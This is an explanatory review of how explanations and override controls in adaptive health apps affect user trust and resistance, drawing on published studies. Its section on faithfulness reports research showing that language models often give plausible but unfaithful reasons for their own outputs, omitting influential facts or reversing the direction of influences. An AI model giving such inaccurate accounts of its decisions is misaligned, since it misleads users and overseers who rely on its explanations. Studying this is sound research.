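# Explanations and User Override Controls in Adaptive Health Software: Effects on Trust and Resistance

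## Adaptive health software, trust and resistance

Adaptive health software changes its advice, goals, doses, timing or screens in response to data about the person using it. Examples include fitness apps that change a step goal, phone programs that choose when to message someone trying to quit smoking, and medication assistants that log a pill without asking. A change the software makes by itself is an *adjustment*.

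Adaptive health software makes adjustments because people's needs differ and change from day to day, so a fixed program fits few of them for long. But a user who never asked for a change may distrust it, undo it or delete the app. Designers usually propose explaining why the software made the change, letting users refuse, reverse or set such changes, or both. These measures could increase trust in the software, help people accept the right adjustments and refuse the wrong ones, or do one without the other. Companies have an interest in trust: in November 2026, Apple and the clinical AI company OpenEvidence began a study of conversational health AI that covers, among other things, what drives consumer trust, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*. Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States, according to Landi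 (2026), in *HLTH26*.

### The adaptation cycle

Take an invented walking app whose user aims for 8,000 steps a day. One morning, after she has slept badly, the app lowers the goal to 6,500. The whole cycle runs like this:

1. Data come in. A wristband tracks movement and heart rate overnight and passes the app a figure, say four hours and fifty minutes of sleep.
2. The app updates its model of the user. It compares the figure with her usual seven hours and files her under "poorly rested". The model may be no more than a few stored numbers and labels, but it amounts to a claim about a person, and the claim can be false.
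3. A rule produces a decision. At seven each morning, if the label reads "poorly rested", the rule takes 1,500 steps off the goal.
4. The adjustment appears. The screen now shows 6,500.
5. The user responds. She keeps the new goal, puts the old one back, or never looks. Her response and her step count become part of the next day's data.

Most of these parts have names from research on *just-in-time adaptive interventions*, software that uses sensor data or self-reports to choose when to prompt a user and with what. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the terms with a program for quitting smoking. The tailoring variable is the information that guides the choice, in this case the user's own report of stress. Decision points are the times when the software chooses, which in this program come every two hours of the waking day. Decision rules are if-then statements that use the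 tailoring variable to select an option at each decision point: an easy coping exercise, a more demanding one, or no prompt.

Systems differ in how often they make decisions and what they base them on. In eleven of the studies reviewed in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, there was a decision point every minute. The type 2 diabetes lifestyle program in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* made decisions only once or twice a day, after a short questionnaire, and used a stock of older messages if the user left the questionnaire blank. The walking study in *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* combined several conditions, including whether the person was on track for the day's step goal and whether an algorithm predicted at least an 80%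 chance of walking in the next three hours. People wrote rules like these by hand for years. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, designers increasingly use AI and control engineering to fit the rules to the individual.

An adjustment can go wrong at any step before the user sees it. The wristband may have slipped and given a wrong reading, or it may have correctly recorded a short night's sleep, and the software then labelled the user tired when she feels fine. *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford et al., 2026) notes a related problem with prompts, which is that a sensor can detect that someone is sitting still but not whether they are resting on purpose. A free half-hour in the calendar is also a poor guide to whether someone is willing to exercise then, and prompts that treat free time as willingness annoy people.

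### Five systems in use or on trial

An *adaptive interface* changes the screen itself. *Designing Adaptive User Interfaces for mHealth Applications Targeting Chronic Disease* (Wang, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diabetes app that normally shows a standard home page. When the user's blood sugar falls too low, the app closes off less urgent sections and prominently displays an emergency contact button.

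HeartSteps is a much-studied just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalyses its first trial, in which 37 adults received an activity tracker and a phone app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomly either sent a walking suggestion tailored to the person's context or sent nothing. It sent no suggestions to people who were already walking.

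You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, built a prototype that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it. They made three versions. The first waits for the user to confirm before recording, the second records at once and offers an undo button, and the third is fully automatic, starting by itself with no confirmation step or undo button.

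Automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm uses glucose sensor readings to change the dose from a pump, has much higher stakes than setting a step goal.

The AI health coach is the newest of the five. Google's version came out of preview in May 2026. It draws on sleep and fitness data, location, weather and, if users share them, medical records. Google says the coach suggests a daily focus based on the user's "readiness", progress and the weather.

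### Who makes the change

Wang and colleagues distinguish changes the system makes (*adaptivity*) from changes the user makes (*adaptability*), such as enlarging the font. They call adaptation *mixed-initiative* when the user and system share the work. In the walking app, the overnight cut to 6,500 is adaptivity. It would be adaptability if the walker typed 6,500 into a settings page herself, and mixed-initiative adaptation if the app proposed 6,500 and waited for her tap.

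Most products mix these. HeartSteps users chose the times of day when suggestions could arrive, and the software determined whether to send one. Google's coach proposes a focus for the day, but users can tell it to change their goals.

Leaving every change to the user may not be safe. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), writing about pilots and plant operators in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, point out that user-made changes work only if people can judge their own mental state, which tired people may do badly. The same concern applies to someone with dangerously low blood sugar, who is in a poor position to look for a simpler screen.

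### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on the software when a mistake would matter. Letting an app choose the colour of a chart requires no trust, because a mistake there would be harmless. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering autopilots, ships and paper mills, treats trust as an attitude and distinguishes it from behaviour. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting or following the software's adjustments, whether or not the user reports trusting it.

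*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the software is. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph, with the machine's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads people to misuse a system by relying on it where it fails. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while it took them off course and aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust also has to be specific. The walker may have good reason to trust the app's step count but little reason to trust its sleep score, so a single level of trust in the app would be wrong for at least one of them.

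Trust and reliance don't always go together. The walker may think the sleep score is junk but leave her goal at 6,500 steps because changing it takes four taps, so she relies on software she doesn't trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also doubted AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but used AI anyway, in part because of social barriers to asking a human expert. The walker could instead think 6,500 is a sensible goal but walk 9,000 steps because a friend is visiting. Her trust in the software is intact, but she isn't relying on it that day. Lee and See note that lack of time or the effort of using a system can also keep people from relying on one they trust.

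Calibrated trust need not be high. If a wristband's sleep score is wrong every other night, and a user knows this and checks the score against how she feels, her trust is low but well calibrated. A neighbour who believes every reading from the same wristband has higher trust, but it is poorly calibrated.

### Two sorts of resistance

*Resistance* means refusing, ignoring, working around or abandoning the software because it acts by itself. People can resist software they trust. For example, an app might lower a walker's step goal from 8,000 to 6,500 on a day when she is tired. She may agree that the new goal is right, and would have gladly accepted it if she had asked for it, but she changes it back because she does not want a phone to manage her.

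A user may put her goal back to 8,000 on two mornings for different reasons, even though the app's log looks identical. On the first morning, she is resisting being managed, and a more accurate sensor would not change her mind. On the second, she is resisting a wrong adjustment, made because her wristband slipped off overnight and the app recorded only four of the eight hours she slept. A designer should want her to resist in the second case.

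Users of Google's coach have complained about both bad advice and unwanted comments. In June 2026, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) collected users' complaints about bad fitness advice. Users also objected to inane comments on things they had already done, and by August Google had added an option to hide the coach's insights from the app's main view, according to TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'*. This option suits people who want to be left alone but does not improve the advice, though the two complaints overlap because an inane comment is also a bad one. *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (Bhatia, 2026) raised another objection, that the AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. These press reports show that such resistance exists, but not how common it is.

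### What the measures miss

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people, after they use the software, to rate their agreement with statements such as "I trust the system to identify medications accurately", from You and Zhou's questionnaire. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) lists several standard instruments, including the Trust Of Automated Systems Test, which scores how well people feel they understand a system separately from how well they think it performs. A high rating does not show whether the software deserves that trust. The name of a scale can also mislead. You and Zhou's "trust and reliance" score combines direct statements of trust with an item about double-checking the system's output, so it does not measure trust alone. They therefore interpret it as a measure of *perceived* calibrated reliance.

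Acceptance rates count how often people follow an adjustment or leave it in place. Because they measure behaviour, they avoid the gap between what people say and what they do. But they also count adjustments that people didn't notice, so a walker who fails to notice a lowered goal on ten mornings adds ten acceptances. They also don't separate right adjustments from wrong ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers use much the same figure, how often people follow the AI, to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different ideas. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that improve on this by checking whether the advice people followed was correct. This requires someone to know the correct answer, which is simple enough in a laboratory task but much harder for a step goal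 on a day when the walker is tired.

Overrides, meaning a user's refusals, reversals or replacements of particular adjustments, are an obvious but imperfect measure of resistance. They don't show why a user objected, as in the example of the walker's two mornings, and they depend on what the interface allows. The fully automatic version in You and Zhou's study had no routine undo button, so a count of undos would be zero however much people disliked it.

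Dropout is difficult to interpret as resistance. Deleting an app is one of the strongest forms of resistance, but people also leave because they have recovered, lost the charger or grown bored, and those who leave seldom fill in the last questionnaire. Missing participants are ambiguous even within a single session. You and Zhou collected 53 responses and based their main comparisons on 32. Nine of the others were incomplete, and twelve came from people who had completed only a single-condition version of the survey, which does not suggest resistance. Excluding participants can also hide resistance. The reanalysis of HeartSteps left out everyone who had never interacted with the app, which reduced the sample from 37 to 27. That is reasonable for a study of how well suggestions work, but those ten people may be the most important ones for a study of resistance.

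### Reasons and control

The first proposed remedy is an *explanation*, which gives the reason for a particular adjustment or describes how the software makes adjustments in general. The walking app might add a line under the new goal, "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min." The second is *control*, which covers overrides and *customisation*, settings that let a user decide in advance what the software may adjust. The app could offer a button that restores the goal of 8,000, or a setting that prevents any goal below 7,000.

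There are decent reasons to expect explanations to help. Lee and See hold that people base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). If the app shows only the new step goal, the walker has only its performance to judge, and she gets little feedback about whether the goal was right. With the line about sleep, she also learns something about the process and can guess which mornings will bring a lower goal. She can also catch the error from the slipped wristband, because she knows that four hours and fifty minutes of sleep is wrong. In Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' laboratory study, 16 people viewed the software's picture of their daily routine and were willing to correct its mistakes. Such explanations are rare in practice, though. The review of just-in-time interventions found only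 one study whose prompt explicitly explained why it had appeared.

Control also makes the app more predictable, because a floor of 7,000 steps rules out certain surprises whether or not the walker understands the algorithm. An undo button lets her reverse mistakes, so she risks less by letting the app act. Control also respects her autonomy as the person who decides how far she walks. An explanation can do this a little, by treating her as someone to whom the app's makers owe a reason, but it doesn't change who decides.

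If that is right, an explanation should mainly help users who think an adjustment is a mistake, while those who object to being managed would need an override control. Both features could also backfire. A user may accept a walking goal based on a bad reading because the explanation sounds plausible, or use an easy undo to cancel rest they need.

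## How an app produces reasons for its adjustments

The line "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min" answers only one of the questions a walker might have about her new step goal. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022), in *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, showed 92 people a mock-up of a stress-monitoring app and asked how likely they were to wonder about four things: why they got this result, how the app reached it, why they didn't get a different one, and what they would have to change to get one. A fifth question, how certain the result is, matters whenever the data could be wrong.

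Suppose the walking app counts any night under six hours as a poor one. It could then answer all five questions.

| Question | What the walking app could show |
|---|---|
| Why this adjustment? | "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min." |
| How does the app work? | "Every morning at seven, the app checks your sleep. After a night under six hours, it takes 1,500 steps off your goal." |
| Why not something else? | "Not 5,000, because a poor night takes off 1,500 steps however short it was." |
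| What would change the result? | "With six hours of sleep, your goal would have stayed at 8,000." |
| How sure is it? | "Your wristband lost contact during the night, so this sleep figure may be too low." |

The answer to what would change the result is called a *counterfactual*. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the input x′ closest to the real input x for which the model f gives a different output (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). Here x is 4 hours 50 minutes of sleep, x′ is six hours, and the distance between them is 70 minutes. The walker can't change how long she slept, but she now knows the threshold and can judge whether an inaccurate reading put her below it.

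Weitz and André's participants said they would ask "why", "how" and "what to change", but their interest in asking "why not" was no different from the midpoint of the scale. This finding may not apply to step goals, because a walker whose goal was 8,000 steps yesterday has an obvious alternative to ask about.

### Reading off the rule

If the app runs on if-then rules, it can record which rule fired and with what values, then insert those values into a prepared sentence. The same record supplies the threshold for the counterfactual. The reason shown is the reason the goal changed, provided that someone updates the sentences when the rules change. If a developer changes the threshold to five and a half hours but doesn't update the text, the app will misinform users about how it works.

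A rule doesn't show whether the sleep reading was right, or why the designer chose 1,500 steps rather than 500. A model that learns its behaviour from data may have no readable rule.

### Dividing the change among the inputs

For learned models, a common method is *attribution*, which gives each input a share of the output. Suppose the walking app now uses a model with two inputs, last night's sleep and yesterday's activity, and produces these goals:

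| | Normal day yesterday | Hard day yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal sleep** | 8,000 | 7,600 |
| **Short sleep** | 7,400 | 6,500 |

Short sleep alone takes off 600 steps and a hard day alone takes off 400. Together they take off 1,500, so there are 500 extra steps to divide between them. The most widely used attribution method, SHAP, borrows its answer from cooperative game theory, as *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) explains. It averages each input's contribution over all the combinations of the others. With two inputs, that means adding them in both orders:

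- Sleep first: sleep takes the goal from 8,000 to 7,400 (−600), then the hard day takes it to 6,500 (−900).
- Hard day first: the hard day takes the goal from 8,000 to 7,600 (−400), then sleep takes it to 6,500 (−1,100).

The average for sleep is −850 steps and the average for the hard day is −650, which together account for the full drop from 8,000 to 6,500. The app could show "Short sleep: −850 steps. Hard day yesterday: −650 steps."

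A user could easily misread those numbers. With normal sleep, her goal would have been 7,600, which is 1,100 steps higher rather than the 850 attributed to sleep, so an attribution is a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. The shares also describe the model rather than her body, and nobody has shown that a short night reduces her energy by 850 steps' worth. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), methods of this kind replace a complicated model with a simpler approximation, which introduces its own errors.

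Lists of contributions are also hard to read. In tests of *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, SHAP's contributions added up almost perfectly but scored 0.27 for sensemaking. A language model's summaries scored 0.79 and still covered 94% of the attribution. This is the main reason to have a language model write the explanations.

### Having a language model write the reason

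A language model can put into words a rule or attribution from other software. It can also make the adjustment itself and generate its own reason, which researchers call a *self-explanation*. In *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards*, Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026) built a system of the second kind that rearranges a screen of health measures such as steps, sleep and heart rate.

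The system begins with a questionnaire about the user's goals, stress and taste in charts. After that it collects three signals: clicks on the like and dislike buttons attached to each panel, panels the user drags to a new place, and time the cursor spends over a panel, ignoring anything under half a second. Ordinary code turns these signals into English sentences and assembles a prompt with six layers:

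1. *Time of day.* From 5:00 to 11:00, for instance, the prompt asks for sleep and readiness measures and tells the model to hide calories burned.
2. *Behaviour.* This layer lists the three measures at the top of the screen and the three that the user hovered over longest, with the designers' interpretation of each. They interpret long hovering as interest, so the prompt asks for a wider panel or a more detailed chart.
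3. *Likes and dislikes.* The prompt treats a dislike as a fixed constraint.
4. *Profile.* The questionnaire answers go here.
5. *Technical limits.* These are the data that exist and the kinds of panel that can show them.
6. *Output format.*

The model, GPT-5-mini, then returns the new layout, a suggested action, a scientific reason for the action, and an explanation of the layout in a single response. One user, Sarah, wanted to lose weight and had disliked the panels for today's steps and resting heart rate. Her new dashboard left out both panels and started with a wide chart of her weekly steps. A banner suggested a drink of water and a brisk ten-minute walk, and a question-mark button next to it opened the two explanations.

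Errors can enter such a rationale through the information the model receives. If a user hovers over a chart because it confuses them, the app will enlarge the chart and may explain that the user is very interested in it. A less obvious error occurs in the second layer, which gives the model the top three measures in the stored layout and describes them as ones the user dragged into place. If the user has never moved anything, the model may attribute to the user choices that it made itself in the previous round.

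Santilli and colleagues had six people use their prototype with synthetic health data. They acknowledge that the study didn't test whether the new layouts were easier to use, reduced mental effort or improved anyone's health, and that the system can't check whether an adjustment helped. They call their interpretation of hovering a heuristic and plan a longer study with users.

They are more confident about the explanations. They argue that the rationale directly captures the logic of the adaptation because the model writes it together with the layout. For one user, Elena, they write that the stored rationale "confirms" that the system combined all three signals, but the model's own account can't confirm this.

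### Whether the reason is the real one

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the adjustment, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Suppose a language model sees the walker's sleep data and packed calendar, lowers her goal, and writes "because you slept badly." If it would have lowered the goal after a good night too, the reason is plausible but unfaithful. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful in general. They argue that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to how it arrived at that answer.

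Researchers can test whether a model's explanations cite the facts that influenced its answers by changing the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) removed one fact at a time from 30 medical exam questions about imaginary patients. They measured how far each removal shifted a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that fact. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error. One question concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less influence.

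Another test is to have the model produce a counterfactual and check whether it works. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten open-weight models classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their own answer, and classify the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the model was wrong about what its decision depended on. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. A prompt can make a model's reasons look better while making them less faithful. When instructed to identify the key evidence first, models made edits that looked more like what human annotators would have chosen but were less likely to change the answer.

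*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a variant of the test that keeps the question unchanged. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation passes if the model's answer then changes to match. This seems a weaker test, since a model that changes its answer to fit any reason it receives would pass.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable result by asking what an explanation is good for. If the walker knows that short sleep lowered her goal, she should be better at guessing what the app will do after a long night. The researchers gave other language models a decision by the model under test, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement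 that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was still around 7% for leading models of early 2026.

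These results are only partial evidence against the view that self-explanations are merely stories. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. These produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The consistent difference suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own workings, but another model's sensible guess provided most of the benefit.

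Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter the input, on the grounds that language models give different answers on different runs, react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, and sometimes answer from memory regardless of the input. Randomness, at least, doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For one model that Mayne and colleagues checked, a perfect predictor would have scored 78%, while the explanations scored 36%.

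Nobody has reported such a test on the Santilli dashboard, but it would be easy to run. A researcher could delete the record of a user's hovering, regenerate the layout several times and see whether the panel is still wide. Each run takes five to eight seconds and costs about a fifth of a cent.

A language model's text is easier to check when it only rewords an attribution, because it can be compared with the attribution table. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) made this comparison for decisions about credit, jobs and education. The best of five models described the direction of an input's influence correctly 99% of the time and the worst 71%. Most errors were what the paper calls *plausible falsehoods*, which sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. GPT-4o mini, for example, described one to five years of work experience as counting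 against employees in 37 of 39 cases where it had counted in their favour. It also wrote, for some students in poor health, that their health was affecting their results, although its prompt stated that the predictive model hadn't used health. In a credit case from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a fluent summary reversed the direction of three of the four influences that could be checked.

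There is less evidence from health. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model working alone usually got the direction of a patient's risk right, but its reasons matched the attributions only modestly. That comparison covered only 14 cases.

Developers can build the check into the app. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each input's value, direction and rank from the draft text. The system then compares them with the attribution table and reports any errors. This check is worth having when the app must turn a long attribution into prose. For a step goal that depends on one rule, a prewritten sentence is safer and just as readable.

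### Showing the reason to the user

A reason that was true when the app produced it can become outdated. Marcus, another user of the Santilli dashboard, rearranged his panels after the model had generated them, but the stored rationale still described the old order. An app could avoid this by dating its reasons or removing them once the user changes something.

In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried out explanations in the morning and evening. KRIYA is a prototype wellbeing companion that discusses step and sleep data with the user. Its morning forecast uses sleep, schedule and weather to estimate the day ahead, and the user picks a realistic range of steps instead of a single target. In the evening, KRIYA compares the result with that range and suggests what might explain any difference. In the walking app, a reason given in the morning lets the user object before she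 acts on the new goal. An evening explanation can take account of her day, but it comes too late to change how she responds to that day's goal.

Weitz and colleagues compared three formats for explaining a stress reading. One let users ask the app questions, another showed each input as a circle sized by its influence, and the third had controls for changing an input and seeing the result. Participants were about equally satisfied with all three, but when asked which they would use in daily life, 57% chose asking questions, 24% the circles and 20% the controls.

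Most of these participants (73%) also preferred the more detailed explanation, and 63% said they would spend at least two minutes understanding it. However, they were taking a paid survey about an imaginary reading, and may be less patient with an app that changes their goal every morning. When an explanation has a word limit, adding one kind of content can also leave less room for others. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their models a limit of 250 words, and when one model included a disclaimer about discrimination, it mentioned fewer than half as many of the applicant's secondary details.

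The 18 students who tried KRIYA had mixed reactions to stated uncertainty. One said that mistakes were fine as long as the system presented its explanation as "just a guess" and not as fact. Another was less satisfied with a figure of 30% and wanted to know where the percentages were coming from. Admitting uncertainty also wouldn't excuse some errors, such as a wrong step count, which one student said would give a wrong picture of everything else. Another found it "weird" when KRIYA asked about things beyond the information it had been given. So "your wristband lost contact during the night" would probably help the walker more than "confidence: 70%", because it identifies what might be wrong and she can check it against how she slept.

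The students also disagreed about how much effort they wanted to put into explanations. Several liked getting reasons as well as numbers, and one wanted to add their own because they found KRIYA's too generic. But another wanted to click one thing and be done, and complained that there was "a lot going on". A third might use it in the morning, but not on a busy day. These were single sessions with invented data and scripted replies, so they can't show how much explanation people would tolerate after a month. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a quick look and a longer discussion. The walking app could do that by keeping the line about 4 hours 50 minutes on the screen and showing its other four answers only when the user taps for more.

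## Do explanations raise trust and reduce resistance?

On average, people rate AI systems as slightly more trustworthy when the systems give explanations. It is less clear whether explanations also reduce resistance, because most of the experiments recorded opinions in a single sitting and couldn't show whether anyone later ignored or deleted the software.

### The average effect on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). If the correlation came entirely from giving explanations to a random half of users, the average user with an explanation would trust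 the system more than about 66% of users without one do.

The confidence interval is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Atf and Lewis found "pronounced" differences between studies, so the average doesn't reliably predict how an explanation would affect trust in a particular app. A correlation also can't show that explanations caused the trust. Developers who explain a system may also have built a better one, and users could trust it for that reason.

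Experiments from 2026 avoid that problem by changing the explanation while keeping the system the same, and their results mostly agree with the average. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an AI system reviewed software code and gave a verdict alone, a verdict with reasons, or a verdict with reasons and highlighting of the lines they referred to. People trusted the system significantly more with reasons and highlighting than with the verdict alone. After allowing for differences between people, the version they used accounted for about 20% of the remaining variation in trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote text to accompany charts that explain AI predictions. Trust ratings rose in all seven scenarios, significantly in six.

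Neither of those systems changed anything in a user's daily life. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* is closer to health software, since it tested how information about a skin-cancer detector's limitations affected lay users' trust. The information people received accounted for 2.4% of the variation in scores on a general trust questionnaire and 5.4% of the variation in trust ratings during the task. How trusting people were beforehand also predicted both measures.

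### Comparing kinds of explanation

An early test in health software found little sign that better explanations produce more trust, as they should if explanations work by giving people useful information. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) first examined ten commercial symptom checkers, apps that suggest what illness a user may have. Most gave a one-sentence reason. Some named the one or two symptoms that had most influenced the result, and others gave the number of people with the same symptoms who had received the same diagnosis.

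The researchers then showed 750 healthy adults in the UK a three-minute video of a chatbot consultation that ended in a diagnosis. They randomly varied whether the diagnosis was migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot gave either one of the two usual kinds of reason, a counterfactual, or no reason. The counterfactual for migraine was "If you didn't feel sick I'd have suggested you have a tension headache." The reason based on other patients used a large number, 8,217, because people in pilot interviews had taken smaller numbers as a sign of less advanced AI.

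Participants answered twelve questions about their faith in the explanation, willingness to act on it, satisfaction and understanding. The type of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Judging by the reported statistics, the type of explanation accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in faith for migraine and 1% for temporal arteritis. Participants' stated willingness to use such an app didn't differ significantly between groups either.

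The disease made more difference than the explanation. Among people given no reason, those who saw the migraine diagnosis scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on understanding than those who saw temporal arteritis. When the chatbot named the symptoms that influenced its diagnosis, people had more faith in the explanation for temporal arteritis than in the one for migraine. Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people compare an explanation with what they already know, so someone familiar with migraine can think of other causes of a headache and wonder why the chatbot didn't rule them out.

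The researchers also conclude that the type of explanation matters more when the disease is unfamiliar. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). The experiment may also have missed small effects. The researchers aimed for 200 people per type of explanation, then analysed the two diseases separately, which left fewer than 100 people in most of the groups they compared. Participants were also watching someone else's consultation, and a person with a real headache might pay more attention to the explanation.

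Woodcock and colleagues had expected the counterfactual to do best. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people who ask "why?" usually mean "why this and not that?", and a counterfactual answers that question. *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders* (Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on recipe advice, with a worse result. Its *contrastive* explanations compared the recommended recipe with a similar one that suited the user less well. Eighty people, mostly students, each saw three recipes with three explanations apiece and rated how effective and convincing the explanations were.

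Contrastive explanations scored lower than those describing the recipe's features and those based on other users' choices (p = 0.02 for both). Participants also found the contrastive ones too detailed and harder to understand. But the gap was significant for only one of the three methods the system used to pick recipes, so the wording of those particular explanations may have been the problem. Buzcu and colleagues had no group without explanations and didn't measure trust directly, so their results can help a designer choose between explanations but not decide whether to include one.

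The same limitation applies to a series of studies on an app for people with chronic pain. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) built a pain logbook that asks users what happened during a flare-up and how they reacted. The app then chooses from 39 short modules, using rules written with ergonomists and prevention advisers. If a user reports feeling scared, for example, it may recommend a mindfulness exercise. The text explanation is that negative emotions increase the perception of pain, while the visual explanation lists all the themes in the user's entry and highlights the most influential.

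The researchers developed these explanations in stages. During a four-month trial with 249 people, some users complained that the texts were too general and ignored what they had been doing when the pain began, so the team wrote more specific ones. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026) describes a small study in which 11 people compared six designs. They strongly preferred the kind that showed how much each theme had contributed, and had problems with designs that drew attention to their negative emotions.

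In the last stage, 262 people who had lived with chronic pain used the logbook twice, first with either text or visuals and then with both. Of those who started with visuals, 84% preferred the combination, as did 74% of those who started with text. Participants also rated the combination more useful, but Szymanski and colleagues found no change in trust (p = 1.00 after correcting for multiple tests).

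*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users*, the later journal version, contradicts this. It also describes a study of 262 people, but reports that the combination significantly increased trust. The 2023 figures are hard to reconcile with that increase. When Szymanski and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, trust in the combined version was about 2 points higher in one half and 4 points lower in the other, on a 100-point scale, which averages out to roughly zero. Everyone also saw the combination second, so practice with the logbook could have affected the ratings. There is good evidence that people preferred the combination, but not that it increased their trust.

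### Explanations without content

A *placebic explanation*, named after the placebo, has the form of a reason but gives no information. The idea goes back to an experiment at a library copying machine, where a researcher asked people to let them go first to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a copying machine could say, 93% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

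In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations affect trust in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT made a meal plan for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Ten got real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutrients, and its level of certainty.

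| People out of ten who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they understood how it had processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading sentences that contained no information about how it worked. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues report the numbers without significance tests.

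The salad result may also be due to a promise, included in both the placebic and the real explanations, that users would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The group without explanations didn't get this promise. All four people who chose the salad after a placebic explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. A fair comparison would have given it to all three groups.

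Even so, the experiment shows why a placebic control group is useful. Suppose researchers compare only a real explanation with none. In this case, the number of people who trust the algorithm rises from two to ten, and it would be natural to credit the information in the explanation. The placebic group divides the increase into two parts:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

8 = 7 + 1

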